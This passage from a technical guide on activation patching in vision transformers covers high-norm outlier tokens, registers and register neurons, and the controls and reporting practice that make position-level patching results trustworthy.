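| Position in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

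"Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that the model uses redundant patches as storage. New versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III were therefore trained with register tokens to provide that storage, and the high-norm tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but the experiments used four.

Among the DINOv2 models, only the three largest of six sizes had outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated the measurements on more models and found that size matters less in other families. The small models DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B had outliers, and the norms in OpenCLIP-B were higher than those in the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had none. (DINOv2-S is disputed, since *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) reports that it does repurpose patch tokens.)

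The reassessment also distinguishes high norm from high attention. The two coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, but in DINOv2-L a token can receive much of the class token's attention without having a high norm. Attention maps are therefore unreliable for finding high-norm tokens.

The content of high-norm tokens also varies between models, and a high norm doesn't prove that a token has lost its position information. In OpenCLIP-B, the position probe predicted the exact cell slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error was larger. In PVT-b2, a classifier that shrinks its grid in stages, the probe was right 100% of the time on the highest-norm tokens and 38% of the time on the others.

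A normal norm does not prove that a token is local. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token was inside the object's bounding box. This happened in 42.7% of images for a supervised vision transformer and 41.5% for a version with registers. A ResNet, which is a convolutional network, reached 68.4% with its pooled output in place of the class token. Registers had removed the high-norm patch tokens, but background tokens still resembled the class token, which summarizes the whole image.

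### Choosing a norm threshold

The usual test computes the norm of every patch token at one layer and flags those above a threshold. Darcet and colleagues chose 150 because the norms formed two groups with a gap between them, but warned that the value can vary across models. In DeiT3-S, for example, most norms are between 200 and 900, so a threshold of 150 would flag nearly every token. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

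The threshold also depends on the layer. Jiang and colleagues identified outliers in DINOv2-L at the second-to-last layer because the highest norms drop in the last layer, making outliers hard to distinguish. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, found the same pattern in SigLIP2-B. A researcher who checks only the encoder's output could miss tokens that were extreme at the layer being patched.

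Some researchers flag the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model instead of choosing a fixed cutoff. This rule flags 2% of tokens even if the model has no outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* applied it to DINOv2-S, and the selected tokens didn't come from redundant areas. A probe predicted the ImageNet class from them about as accurately as from ordinary tokens (57.0% against 55.6%). In the largest DINOv2 model, accuracy was 68.3% from the selected tokens and 50.0% from ordinary ones.

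It is better to plot the norms before choosing a threshold, because their distribution differs between models. OpenCLIP-B has two groups, so a cutoff between them separates two kinds of token. DeiT3-S has one broad group with a tail reaching 1,400, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. DINOv2-B has one narrow group, with no outliers to flag.

### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

To find where the outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 arise, Jiang and colleagues recorded the largest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches just afterwards.

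An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a number for every token, called its activation. The MLP multiplies each neuron's fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the token, so a very high activation lengthens the token in a fixed direction. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on the outliers, and their activation maps matched the positions of all the outliers in an image.

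To find such neurons automatically, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the outlier positions, in all layers before the outliers appear, and kept the ten neurons with the highest averages, which they call register neurons. To move the outliers, they took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, wrote that value at a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero at all other positions. The chosen patch token became the outlier and attracted the class token's attention, while the norms of the other patch tokens stayed low. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

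The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave these neurons the register neurons' high activation values. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which a neuron pushes the token, as well as on how high its activation is. They found the same mechanism in DINOv2-L, with 45 register neurons and outliers starting at layer 17 of 24.

Moving an outlier onto a patch hides what the patch shows. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone has written another object's name on it, and it gave the written name as its answer for 50.5% of about 1,000 such photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as after painting over the text (7.6%).

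Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, which removes the outliers without replacing them, reduced OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (its accuracy without training on those labels) from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving every attention head one extra key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, then restored accuracy to 71.3%.

That recovery came from added keys and values that were the same for every image. The model's heads evidently need something in that role to attend to, but for this task the model doesn't need the image-wide information that probes find in outliers. An attention bias learned in training may work less completely, since some high-norm patches remained in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with such a bias using the *DINOv3* recipe.

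### Moving the outliers to an added token

Jiang and colleagues also moved the high-norm outliers from the patch tokens to one extra token, called a test-time register. They initialized this token to all zeros and sent the register neurons' activations to it instead of to a patch. This required no retraining, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

To see what the added token contained, they trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-L/14:

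| Dataset | Class token | Patch token from the image's centre | High-norm patch token | Test-time register | Trained register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.6% | 73.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 88.1% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

The test-time register holds about as much class information as the outliers it replaced. (The trained register comes from a separately trained version of DINOv2, so small differences in that column mean little.)

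One added token seems to be enough. Dividing the activations among five tokens instead of one hardly changed what the last attention layer adds to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985). Trained registers are less interchangeable, with a similarity of 0.834 when Jiang and colleagues combined four of them into one synthetic token.

The method also worked in the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model whose average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Other encoders may need more than one pass. Wu and colleagues found two separate sources of outliers in SigLIP2-So400 and had to apply the method twice, so the norms are worth plotting again after the token is added.

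### Clean attention maps can mislead

Registers make attention maps over patches look cleaner, but the maps leave out whatever the class token takes from the registers. Lappe and Giese measured the class token's attention to registers and patches in the last layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. In the small and base models, the class token attended mainly to patch tokens. The large and giant models placed more attention on the registers. In the giant model, the split varied greatly between images, and for some images the patch tokens received almost no attention.

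Attention weights don't show how much information a token contributes, so Lappe and Giese also ran the last attention layer with only the patch tokens or only the registers, and checked whether the class-token outputs kept the full output's pattern of similarities between images. In the small and base models, patch tokens alone reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. In the giant model, registers alone reproduced it better than patch tokens alone. A classifier trained on the full output also performed poorly on patch-only outputs from the two larger models.

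For one photograph, Lappe and Giese compared the giant model's patch contribution with the complete output of the attention step. The attention map over the patches looked clean, but the two vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092. They note that the mismatch isn't this large for every image.

Choosing a token set from the brightest patches in such a map could therefore select tokens that barely affect the answer at that layer. Those patches may still matter in earlier layers, since the registers must get their information about the image from other tokens. Patching the same positions in a middle layer would test this.

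### Similar vectors, different content

Register vectors from different images can look almost identical. In the giant model's second-to-last layer, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had earlier found similar values for high-norm patch tokens and concluded that these tokens don't depend on the image. That conclusion seems to contradict the probe results, since a probe can predict an image's class from a single high-norm token.

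Lappe and Giese explain that a few extremely large entries dominate the cosine similarity. For example, the invented vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 10,000/10,009, or about 0.999, although they agree only in the first entry. Without that entry, their similarity is zero. If the first entry only marks the token as a storage token and the other two describe the image, the vectors carry different information about the image despite their high similarity.

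The model can use the small entries because each token passes through layer normalisation before attention. This step rescales the vector and multiplies every entry by a trained weight. Lappe and Giese found that it shrinks the dominant entries. The trained matrices that produce keys and values can then give these entries zero weight. In the example, reducing the first entry from 100 to 1 lowers the similarity to 0.1.

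A raw similarity near 1 between the clean and corrupted registers is not a reason to skip patching them. Comparing the vectors after layer normalisation gives a better idea of how much a patch would change.

### Removing registers one at a time

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, tested how many registers a model can lose. In DINOv2-S with four registers, they replaced one register after another with a mean activation. Replacing the first lowered the cosine similarity to the model's normal representation by about 0.01, and replacing a second brought it down to about 0.50. They conclude that the model can lose one register but not two, which would be an example of the redundancy described for patch tokens.

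An earlier experiment on the same checkpoint makes the size of that drop hard to accept. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced all four registers after every block. They tried zeros, the average register activation at each layer, random noise with matching statistics, and registers from other images. They ran the test on DINOv2-S and DINOv3-S, both with registers:

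| All four registers replaced with | Classification, DINOv2-S | Classification, DINOv3-S | Segmentation, DINOv2-S | Segmentation, DINOv3-S | Patch similarity, DINOv2-S | Patch similarity, DINOv3-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% | 0.605 | 0.584 |
| Averages | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 0.959 | 0.999 |
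| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% | 0.952 | 0.998 |

Replacing all four registers with averages left a similarity of 0.959 in DINOv2-S, while Varma and colleagues report about 0.50 after replacing only two. Even replacing registers with zeros lowered similarity less than Varma and colleagues report. They don't specify how they computed the mean. If they averaged over all four registers, each replaced register would have received a vector unlike its usual one, which might explain the difference.

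Their other main experiment has a similar problem. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 and removed the five most active features from the reconstructed register tokens, which lowered similarity by 48.17%. Removing the five least active features lowered it by 47.05%. But the autoencoder reproduces register tokens poorly to begin with (a cosine similarity of about 0.63), and a figure note gives only six active features per token. If both sets of five came from those six, they shared at least four features. If the "least active" features were inactive, removing them did nothing, and the whole drop came from the poor reconstruction. A run with the full reconstruction and no features removed would show how much of the drop came from reconstruction alone.

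Applying the same procedure to high-norm patch tokens lowered similarity by only 0.31%, so Varma and colleagues conclude that registers matter far more than outliers. They counted the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms as outliers, a rate that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the giant model. It is doubtful that DINOv2-S has outliers. Lappe and Giese state that researchers had seen them only in the larger variants, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found none at this size. The experiment may therefore have removed features from ordinary tokens with slightly above-average norms. Varma and colleagues limit their conclusions to layer 8 of the small models.

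Stronger evidence supports testing registers together. Parodi and colleagues set registers in DINOv3-B to zero one at a time, and each lowered classification accuracy by between 0.9 and 1.7 points. These losses add up to 5.2 points, but setting all four registers to zero at once lowered accuracy by 36.5 points. Part of that larger loss comes from the zeros themselves, which are unlike the registers' normal values, but testing one register at a time clearly understates the effect of the group.

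### What a register patch can and cannot change

Replacing registers with those from other images is the closest match to activation patching, and it changed performance on Parodi and colleagues' tasks by no more than about a point. The result was the same in the base models. In contrast, replacing the class token with its average reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Patching a register in small and base models will therefore probably have little effect on a class score, even though the class token gives the registers 18–31% of its attention in the last layer. This test still needs to be run on the large and giant models, where Lappe and Giese found the strongest reliance on registers.

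A class score can also miss what the registers contain. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from an encoder's patch tokens and four registers. They then kept one image's patch tokens and gradually replaced its registers with those of another image. The reconstruction's brightness moved towards the other image's in 19 of 20 cases, and a measure of fine detail related to blur moved the same way in all 20.

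The experiment shows that register vectors contain usable information about overall appearance. It doesn't show that the encoder's later layers use registers the way the decoder does, because the decoder had learned to use them directly. Patching the registers could matter more for judging whether a photograph is dark or blurred than for identifying its object class.

### What copying by index does to high-norm tokens

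In a model without registers, an equal-index copy can do four different things:

| Source token | Target token | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Replaces mainly local content, as intended |
| High-norm | Ordinary | Erases the target patch's local content and adds image-wide information from the source |
| Ordinary | High-norm | Removes one of the target run's storage tokens and inserts local content in its place |
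| High-norm | High-norm | Exchanges image-wide information and tests little about either patch |

At the 2.37% rate that Darcet and colleagues report, an image with 256 patch tokens has about six high-norm tokens. If their positions in the two images are unrelated, about twelve positions pair a high-norm token with an ordinary one (256 × 2 × 0.0237 × 0.9763 = 11.8). A position-by-position map of patching effects could therefore include about twelve effects unrelated to local content.

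Control regions are especially at risk because high-norm tokens tend to come from plain background. At the average rate, a region of 40 tokens has an 85% chance of containing at least one mismatched pair, and the rate should be higher in plain background. The control may then produce a large effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the object's effect isn't specific to the object.

Jiang and colleagues' edits suggest how large the effect of a single mismatched copy in activation patching could be, though no experiment described here measures it. Moving outliers onto written words hid the words almost completely, and removing all the outliers lowered accuracy by 15.7 points. Removing one of six might have very little effect, since attention heads can still use the other five.

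Mismatched pairs also distort gradient estimates. The difference between two ordinary tokens with norm 50 has a length of at most 100. If one token is instead a high-norm token with norm 500, the difference has a length of at least 450. Attribution patching multiplies this difference by the gradient, so the pair can receive a high score just because the difference is large. The true effect may be much smaller, because layer normalisation removes most of the difference in norm between the two tokens before the next attention step.

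In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, copying patch tokens before layer 6 creates no mismatched pairs because the high-norm outliers haven't formed yet. But the copied content can change where they form later, so the norms are worth checking in the patched run as well as in the clean and corrupted runs.

Image pairs edited in place reduce the problem, because their backgrounds are the same and most outliers should form in the same places. Some models also have tokens of this kind at fixed positions. *Tango* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the visual token receiving the most attention was always number 28 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and always number 26 in LLaVA-Video-7B. These tokens were identified by attention, so their norms still need checking. If a high-norm token stays at one position in both images, copying by index at least pairs it with its counterpart.

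### Flagging and separating the outliers

The simplest remedy is to flag every position where either run has a high-norm token at the patched layer. The researcher should choose the threshold from a plot of token norms for that model and layer over a few thousand images. If the norms form only one group, the researcher can report that there was nothing to flag.

The flagged positions then form a separate token set. Suppose copying 40 background tokens gives a recovery of 0.30, copying only the 37 unflagged tokens gives 0.04, and copying only the three flagged tokens gives 0.27. The recovery then comes mostly from three storage tokens rather than from the background as a region, which the 0.30 figure alone would not show.

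Patching the flagged positions inside the object mask brings in the source run's image-wide information, while leaving them out keeps the target run's. It is therefore best to report recovery with and without them. The control region should contain as many flagged positions as the object, or none if the researcher has excluded them from both.

In a vision-language model, each token has to keep its flag through the projector. It isn't clear how much the language model uses these tokens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that visual tokens with higher norms in the encoder received more attention from the language model, while *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of them. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiment described under object regions, replacing high-norm tokens made little difference, so flagging may matter more for patches inside the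 encoder.

### Moving the outliers in both runs

Flagging still leaves the mismatched pairs in the data. A test-time register removes them, provided the researcher uses it in the clean, corrupted and patched runs alike:

1. Find the register neurons for the model and confirm that they can move outliers to a chosen patch.
2. Append the extra token at the end of the sequence, so that the patch tokens keep their indices.
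3. Send the register neurons' activations to that token in every run, and check that no patch token has an extreme norm.
4. Measure the clean and corrupted scores again, because the edit may have changed the gap that recovery is based on.
5. Copy patch tokens by index, and patch the added token separately.

Any test that replaces a whole layer should include the added token. This token brings a ViT-B/16 classifier with a class token to 198 positions, and replacing only the original 197 could give a recovery below 1 even if the code is correct.

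This remedy changes the model, so the results apply to the edited version. Unchanged accuracy is reassuring, but the two versions can still compute nearly all the same labels in different ways. Repeating the main comparison in the original model with the flagged positions left out would show whether the conclusion depends on the edit. The remaining background tokens may also contain image-wide information at normal norms, as they do in models with trained registers, so an unchanged background region is still needed as a control.

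### Patching registers as a group

In models with trained registers, the researcher should copy all the registers together, each into its own slot, because patching them one at a time can miss information that several of them share. A finding about register 2 in one model is also not evidence about register 2 in another, because the numbering has no fixed meaning across models. For example, the class token attends most to the second register in DINOv2-S and to the fourth in DINOv2-B.

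With a class-token readout, recovery for the register group must be 0 before the first block, because the registers start out the same for every image, and after the last block, because the model discards them. In the giant DINOv2 model, Lappe and Giese's results suggest that recovery could still be large just before the last block.

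## Checking and reporting a position-level result

Suppose that copying an object's 20 patch tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run gives a recovery of 0.6. The object may be responsible, but so may a coding error, the number of tokens replaced or a few high-norm tokens in the set. The checks below separate these cases, in roughly the order in which a researcher should run them:

| Check | Expected result | Fault that a different result reveals |
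|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | No change | The code writes somewhere other than where it read, or alters the numbers on the way |
| Replace a full layer | Recovery of 1 | Some tokens are missing from the set, or the image reaches the answer by another route |
| Replace a random set of equal size | Much lower recovery than for the object | The number of tokens matters more than their position |
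| Move the same mask elsewhere | Much lower recovery than for the object | Any connected region would do |
| Use a wrong matching map | Lower recovery | The result doesn't depend on which token goes where |
| Patch in the other direction | An effect, unless other tokens hold the same evidence | The object's tokens are sufficient but not necessary, or the reverse |
| Repeat with other corruptions | A similar pattern | The result depends on one kind of damage |
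| Set high-norm tokens aside | Little change | Storage tokens produce the effect |

### Testing the code

*Neural FOXP2* (2026), a method for editing language models, requires a test that patches a run with its own activations. A run counts only if the model's logits match its ordinary logits within a fixed tolerance when the editing code is on but the edit is zero.

Patching code that never runs also passes this test. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore also sets the activations at each location to zero and requires at least one answer to change. Neither test catches an indexing error if the code reads and writes the same wrong slots. A full-layer patch can't catch one either, because it covers every slot. The test from the worked example does catch this error. When one image in a pair is an in-place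 edit of the other, copying only the changed tokens before the first block must give a recovery of 1.

"No change" can mean a very small change, because computers round differently when they group inputs differently. Kadu and colleagues measured this by repeating their language-model runs in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16. The interaction effects they studied were more than ten times the rounding noise in all 281 runs on the heads of interest, but in only 111 of 268 runs on control heads. They left the comparison between the two groups unresolved. A control effect near zero needs the same check against rounding noise before anyone divides by it or ranks it.

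### Random sets, shifted masks and wrong maps

Bhutani and colleagues restored clean image tokens in blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs and counted how many they needed to repair half as many answers as restoring every token did. In the image encoders of four vision-language models, they needed 12 to 23 tokens when they ranked them by a gradient estimate, compared with 89 to 200 in random order. But in Qwen2-VL, ranking tokens only by the length of their gradient did slightly better than the full estimate (11.1 tokens against 12.2), so beating a random set doesn't show that a selection method is the best available.

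Random tokens are an easy control to beat because they are scattered, as noted under object regions. A stricter control moves the object mask to another part of the image, keeping its size and shape. On a 14 × 14 grid, a 3 × 3 mask fits in 144 places, and 119 of them don't overlap an object in the middle. Suppose the researcher tries 19 of these and the object's own position gives higher recovery than any of them. If position made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 20. When the pair was made by editing the object in place, the two images match outside the object, so patching the shifted mask before the first block has no effect. The control is therefore informative only in later layers.

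Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used regions of this kind in bar charts. They changed the height of one bar by one tick and copied visual tokens from the original chart at the input to the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying the tokens around the changed top of the bar gave a recovery of 0.78, and copying those on its unchanged body gave 0.33. The body had more tokens than the top (an average of 53 against 22), so set size can't explain the difference. The gap stayed at 0.45 when they kept only cases where the top had no more tokens than the body.

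The body has a recovery of 0.33 even though its pixels are the same in both charts. The vision encoder may have spread information about the bar's height down to the body. But Niu and colleagues use the any-overlap rule, so the recovery could also come from boundary cells that belong to both sets. Leaving out the shared cells would help distinguish these explanations.

A wrong matching map, such as one that shifts each source token five columns too far, tests whether the pairing matters, much as the permutation controls for position did. It also helps detect a problem with the logit difference that *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out: a patch can raise the score just by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, and damage lowers that answer's logit. If the clean score is 4 and the corrupted score is −2, a patch that leaves the model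 indifferent between the answers gives a score of 0 and a recovery of 0.33. Wrongly matched tokens, or tokens from an unrelated image, should do similar damage. Reporting the two logits separately also helps detect this problem.

### The other direction, and other corruptions

If a patch replaces complete tokens at one layer, noising a set of tokens has the same result as denoising all the others, because either way the next layer receives a corrupted set and clean tokens everywhere else. Noising 20 of 197 tokens must therefore give the same logits as denoising the other 177, which is another useful test of the code. It also means that noising an object measures whether everything outside the object is enough for the clean answer.

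Bhutani and colleagues use this identity for image and text tokens in vision-language models. In each of their seven models, they found a band of layers in which restoring either group alone repaired at least about half of the answers. The band was 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4. A researcher who patches in only one direction within such a band would find one group sufficient and could easily miss that the other is too.

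One study compared corruptions by choosing strengths of blur, noise and low light that each lowered accuracy by about 15 points. On its main benchmark, the layer at which restoring the image tokens stopped working differed by at most 1.44 layers between corruptions. Matching the accuracy drop seems worthwhile, since *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that slightly weaker noise can leave a language model able to recover the answer unaided.

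A map that matches image content exactly can still pair a high-norm token with an ordinary one. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) compared the shared area of two crops of one photograph, shifted by one patch in each direction. They found CLIP's high-norm tokens in different places in that area, although the pixels were identical.

### Token effects and object location in "Where To Look?"

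In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether the tokens with the strongest effects are the ones that show the object. They started with CLIP, using photographs, phrases such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and a box marking the object in each photograph. The score was the similarity between image and phrase. They corrupted the image with Gaussian noise, restored one token at one layer and calculated recovery.

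They then compared each token's recovery with its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the token's image patch shares with the box, divided by the total area the two cover. Over 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. It was low at every layer and rose slightly in the later ones. In one example, a token with a recovery of 0.718 had an IoU of only 0.049, and several other highly ranked tokens had an IoU of zero. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can matter for the output without lying on the object.

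They repeated the experiment on six vision-language models with two corruptions, blur and the noise used in diffusion models (DDPM):

| Model | Correlation, DDPM noise | Correlation, blur | Strongest token's recovery, DDPM noise | Strongest token's recovery, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
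| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

Qwen's correlation falls by two thirds under blur, and LLaVA-NeXT's changes sign, but every correlation is below 0.1 under both corruptions. The SmolVLM figures come from a single run, the InternVL ones from six and the others from ten. The published standard deviations measure variation between runs, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a different set of photographs.

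### What the overlap measure hides

IoU is a poor measure of whether a patch lies on an object. (The calculations that follow are not in the paper.) Let the box have the area of n image patches, and let c be the share of one patch that the box covers. The shared area is then c and the total area is 1 + n − c, so

IoU = c / (1 + n − c).

For a patch wholly inside the box, c is 1 and the IoU is 1/n. With a box of 20 patches, that is 0.05, and no patch in the image can score higher:

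| Box area, in patches | IoU of a patch wholly inside | IoU of a patch half inside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 49 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The patch in the example with an IoU of 0.049 could lie entirely inside a box of 1/0.049 = 20.4 patches, which is about a tenth of the image on a 14 × 14 grid. It could also lie half inside a box of 9.7 patches. The paper doesn't give the size of the box, so the example isn't evidence that the token was outside the target.

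A better measure is c itself, the share of the patch that the box covers. Whatever the size of the box, c is 1 for every patch wholly inside it and 0 for every patch wholly outside it.

Pooling tokens from images with boxes of different sizes can distort the correlation between effect and IoU. For example, two images on a 14 × 14 grid might have grid-aligned boxes of 4 and 49 patches. If every token inside either box has the same nonzero effect and every token outside has none, the correlation within each image is 1. Pooling all 392 tokens lowers it to 0.50, because a token in the small box has an IoU of 0.25 and one in the large box only 0.02. With c in place of IoU, the pooled correlation is 1.

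Changing the measure isn't always enough, though. If the tokens in a box share a fixed total effect, so that each has 1/4 of it in one image and 1/49 in the other, the pooled correlation is 1 with IoU and 0.50 with c. It is safer to calculate the correlation within each image and then average, because box size is constant within an image and the two measures give nearly the same answer there. Kumar S and colleagues don't say how they combined their 100 samples. If they averaged per-image correlations, using IoU distorted their figure of 0.062 very little.

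Even then, a low correlation doesn't mean that the strong effects are outside the object. Suppose one of the 20 patches in a box, perhaps one showing a face, has all the effect, and the other 195 patches in the image, including the other 19 in the box, have none. The correlation is only 0.21, although the only patch with an effect is on the object.

Another result in the same paper suggests that some models' strong tokens favour the target. For each model, the paper reports how many tokens appear in both of two top-k lists, one apparently ranked by recovery and the other by IoU. The published figures fit k = 10. Under DDPM noise, the two lists for LLaVA-1.5 share 2.0 tokens on average, whereas two random lists of ten from its 576 tokens would share 0.17. If this reading of the figures is right, the top tokens lie on the target much more often than they would by chance, despite a correlation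 of 0.051.

None of this affects the tokens with zero overlap, since an IoU of zero means that no part of the patch lies in the box. If the boxes were resized and cropped in the same way as the images, these tokens show that restoring a patch outside the object can raise the score substantially, though not why it does.

### When the clean-corrupted gap is small

Recovery is the change in score from patching divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so it becomes unstable when the corruption hardly changes the score. A patch that adds 0.1 to the score gives a recovery of 0.025 if the gap is 4, and 2 if the gap is 0.05. With 19 pairs that have a gap of 4 and one that has a gap of 0.05, mean recovery is 0.12, nearly five times the typical value. Dividing the sum of the changes by the sum of the gaps gives 0.026.

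*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* reports noisier recovery for brightness changes, which lowered its three models' accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.0 points. Similar noise could affect the CLIP result in "Where To Look?", because CLIP's similarity scores usually lie in a narrow range and the paper mentions no minimum gap. If blur raises a score, the gap is negative, and a patch that raises the score further gets a negative recovery. This may be why SmolVLM's strongest token has an average recovery of −0.49.

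Studies of language models deal with small gaps in several ways. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) keeps only pairs with a gap above 0.5. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also filters out small gaps and reports that 229 of 256 pairs remained in one task, which lets readers judge how selective the filter was. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) instead counts how often the patched model ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. That count stays bounded however small the gap is, but it misses any change too small to reverse the order.

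The averaging method also affects the result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* weights each recovery score by its own absolute value, so that small scores don't dilute large ones. In the 20-pair example, this would give an average of 1.62, almost entirely from the one unstable pair. The minimum gap rules out a case this extreme, but the weighting still gives the most influence to the largest scores, including those that are large by accident.

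### Explaining strong effects outside the object

A strong effect outside the object has at least four possible explanations, and a separate check can test each:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings suggest the answer | Restore the background before the first block | Recovery is already high there |
| High-norm tokens hold image-wide information | Patch flagged and unflagged background tokens separately | The flagged tokens give most of the recovery |
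| Background tokens hold the object's position | Compare pairs in which the object moves with pairs in which it only changes colour | The background matters mainly when the object moves |
| The clean-corrupted gap is small | Plot recovery against the gap, and repeat without the smallest gaps | The strong effects disappear |

The check for context works because attention hasn't yet mixed the tokens before the first block. If restoring a beach there helps the model recognise a surfboard, the beach itself is evidence for the surfboard. If restoring the background helps only in later layers, attention has probably brought the information there from the object. Adding noise to the whole image, as "Where To Look?" does, allows either explanation. Editing the object in place rules out a difference in context.

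An experiment that uses a score like CLIP's also has to separate the effect of context from that of general image quality, because restoring any clean token could make a noisy photograph more similar to almost every sensible phrase. Subtracting the similarity to a phrase about another object in the same photograph would remove much of this general increase.

The strip swap in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* is a case where the background held positional information, namely the order of the objects. To check the role of high-norm tokens, Bhutani and colleagues compared the 16 tokens that their gradient estimate ranked highest with the 16 that had the highest norms. The two sets shared only 3–10% of their combined tokens, so a high norm doesn't explain why so few tokens could repair the answer. More than one explanation can hold in the same experiment,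 and how much each contributes may change with depth, so these checks should use the layer where the effect appeared.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to rebuild the token set and repeat the patch. The entries on the right describe an invented experiment:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Grid | ViT-B/16 classifier, 224 × 224 pixels, 14 × 14 image patches |
| Token order | Class token, then patch tokens row by row, no registers |
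| Mask rule | Any overlap with the edited pixels, after resizing and cropping |
| Matching map | Equal index |
| Set size | Median 20 tokens, range 9 to 41 |
| Layers | Complete output of each of the 12 blocks, one block at a time |
| Direction | Denoising and noising, with the object recoloured in place |
| Readout | Class token, logit of the clean answer minus logit of the corrupted answer |
| Controls | Recovery for 20 random sets, 19 shifted masks and a wrong map, and for the object without high-norm tokens |
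| Number of pairs | 400 photographs tested, 310 with both answers correct, 296 with a gap above 0.5 |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling photographs |

The reported number of pairs should include those that the researcher excluded. In the image-encoder experiments by Bhutani and colleagues, restoring the 16 top-ranked tokens repaired 24–47% of the answers that were right on the clean image and wrong on the degraded one. Those repairs made up only 4–8% of all the cases tested.

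To compute confidence intervals, the researcher should resample whole images together with all their questions, corruptions and tokens, because results from the same image aren't independent. Niu and colleagues had 500 questions about 417 charts, so resampling charts instead of questions hardly changed their intervals. The grouping matters more for Bhutani and colleagues, whose 128 to 167 image-corruption pairs per model came from 61 to 85 images.

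A report should also state when the researcher chose the layer, the mask rule and the minimum gap. Picking the layer with the highest recovery and reporting that recovery from the same images exaggerates the effect. In one experiment, Niu and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers on 100 questions and measuring the effect on the other 400, with no chart in both groups.
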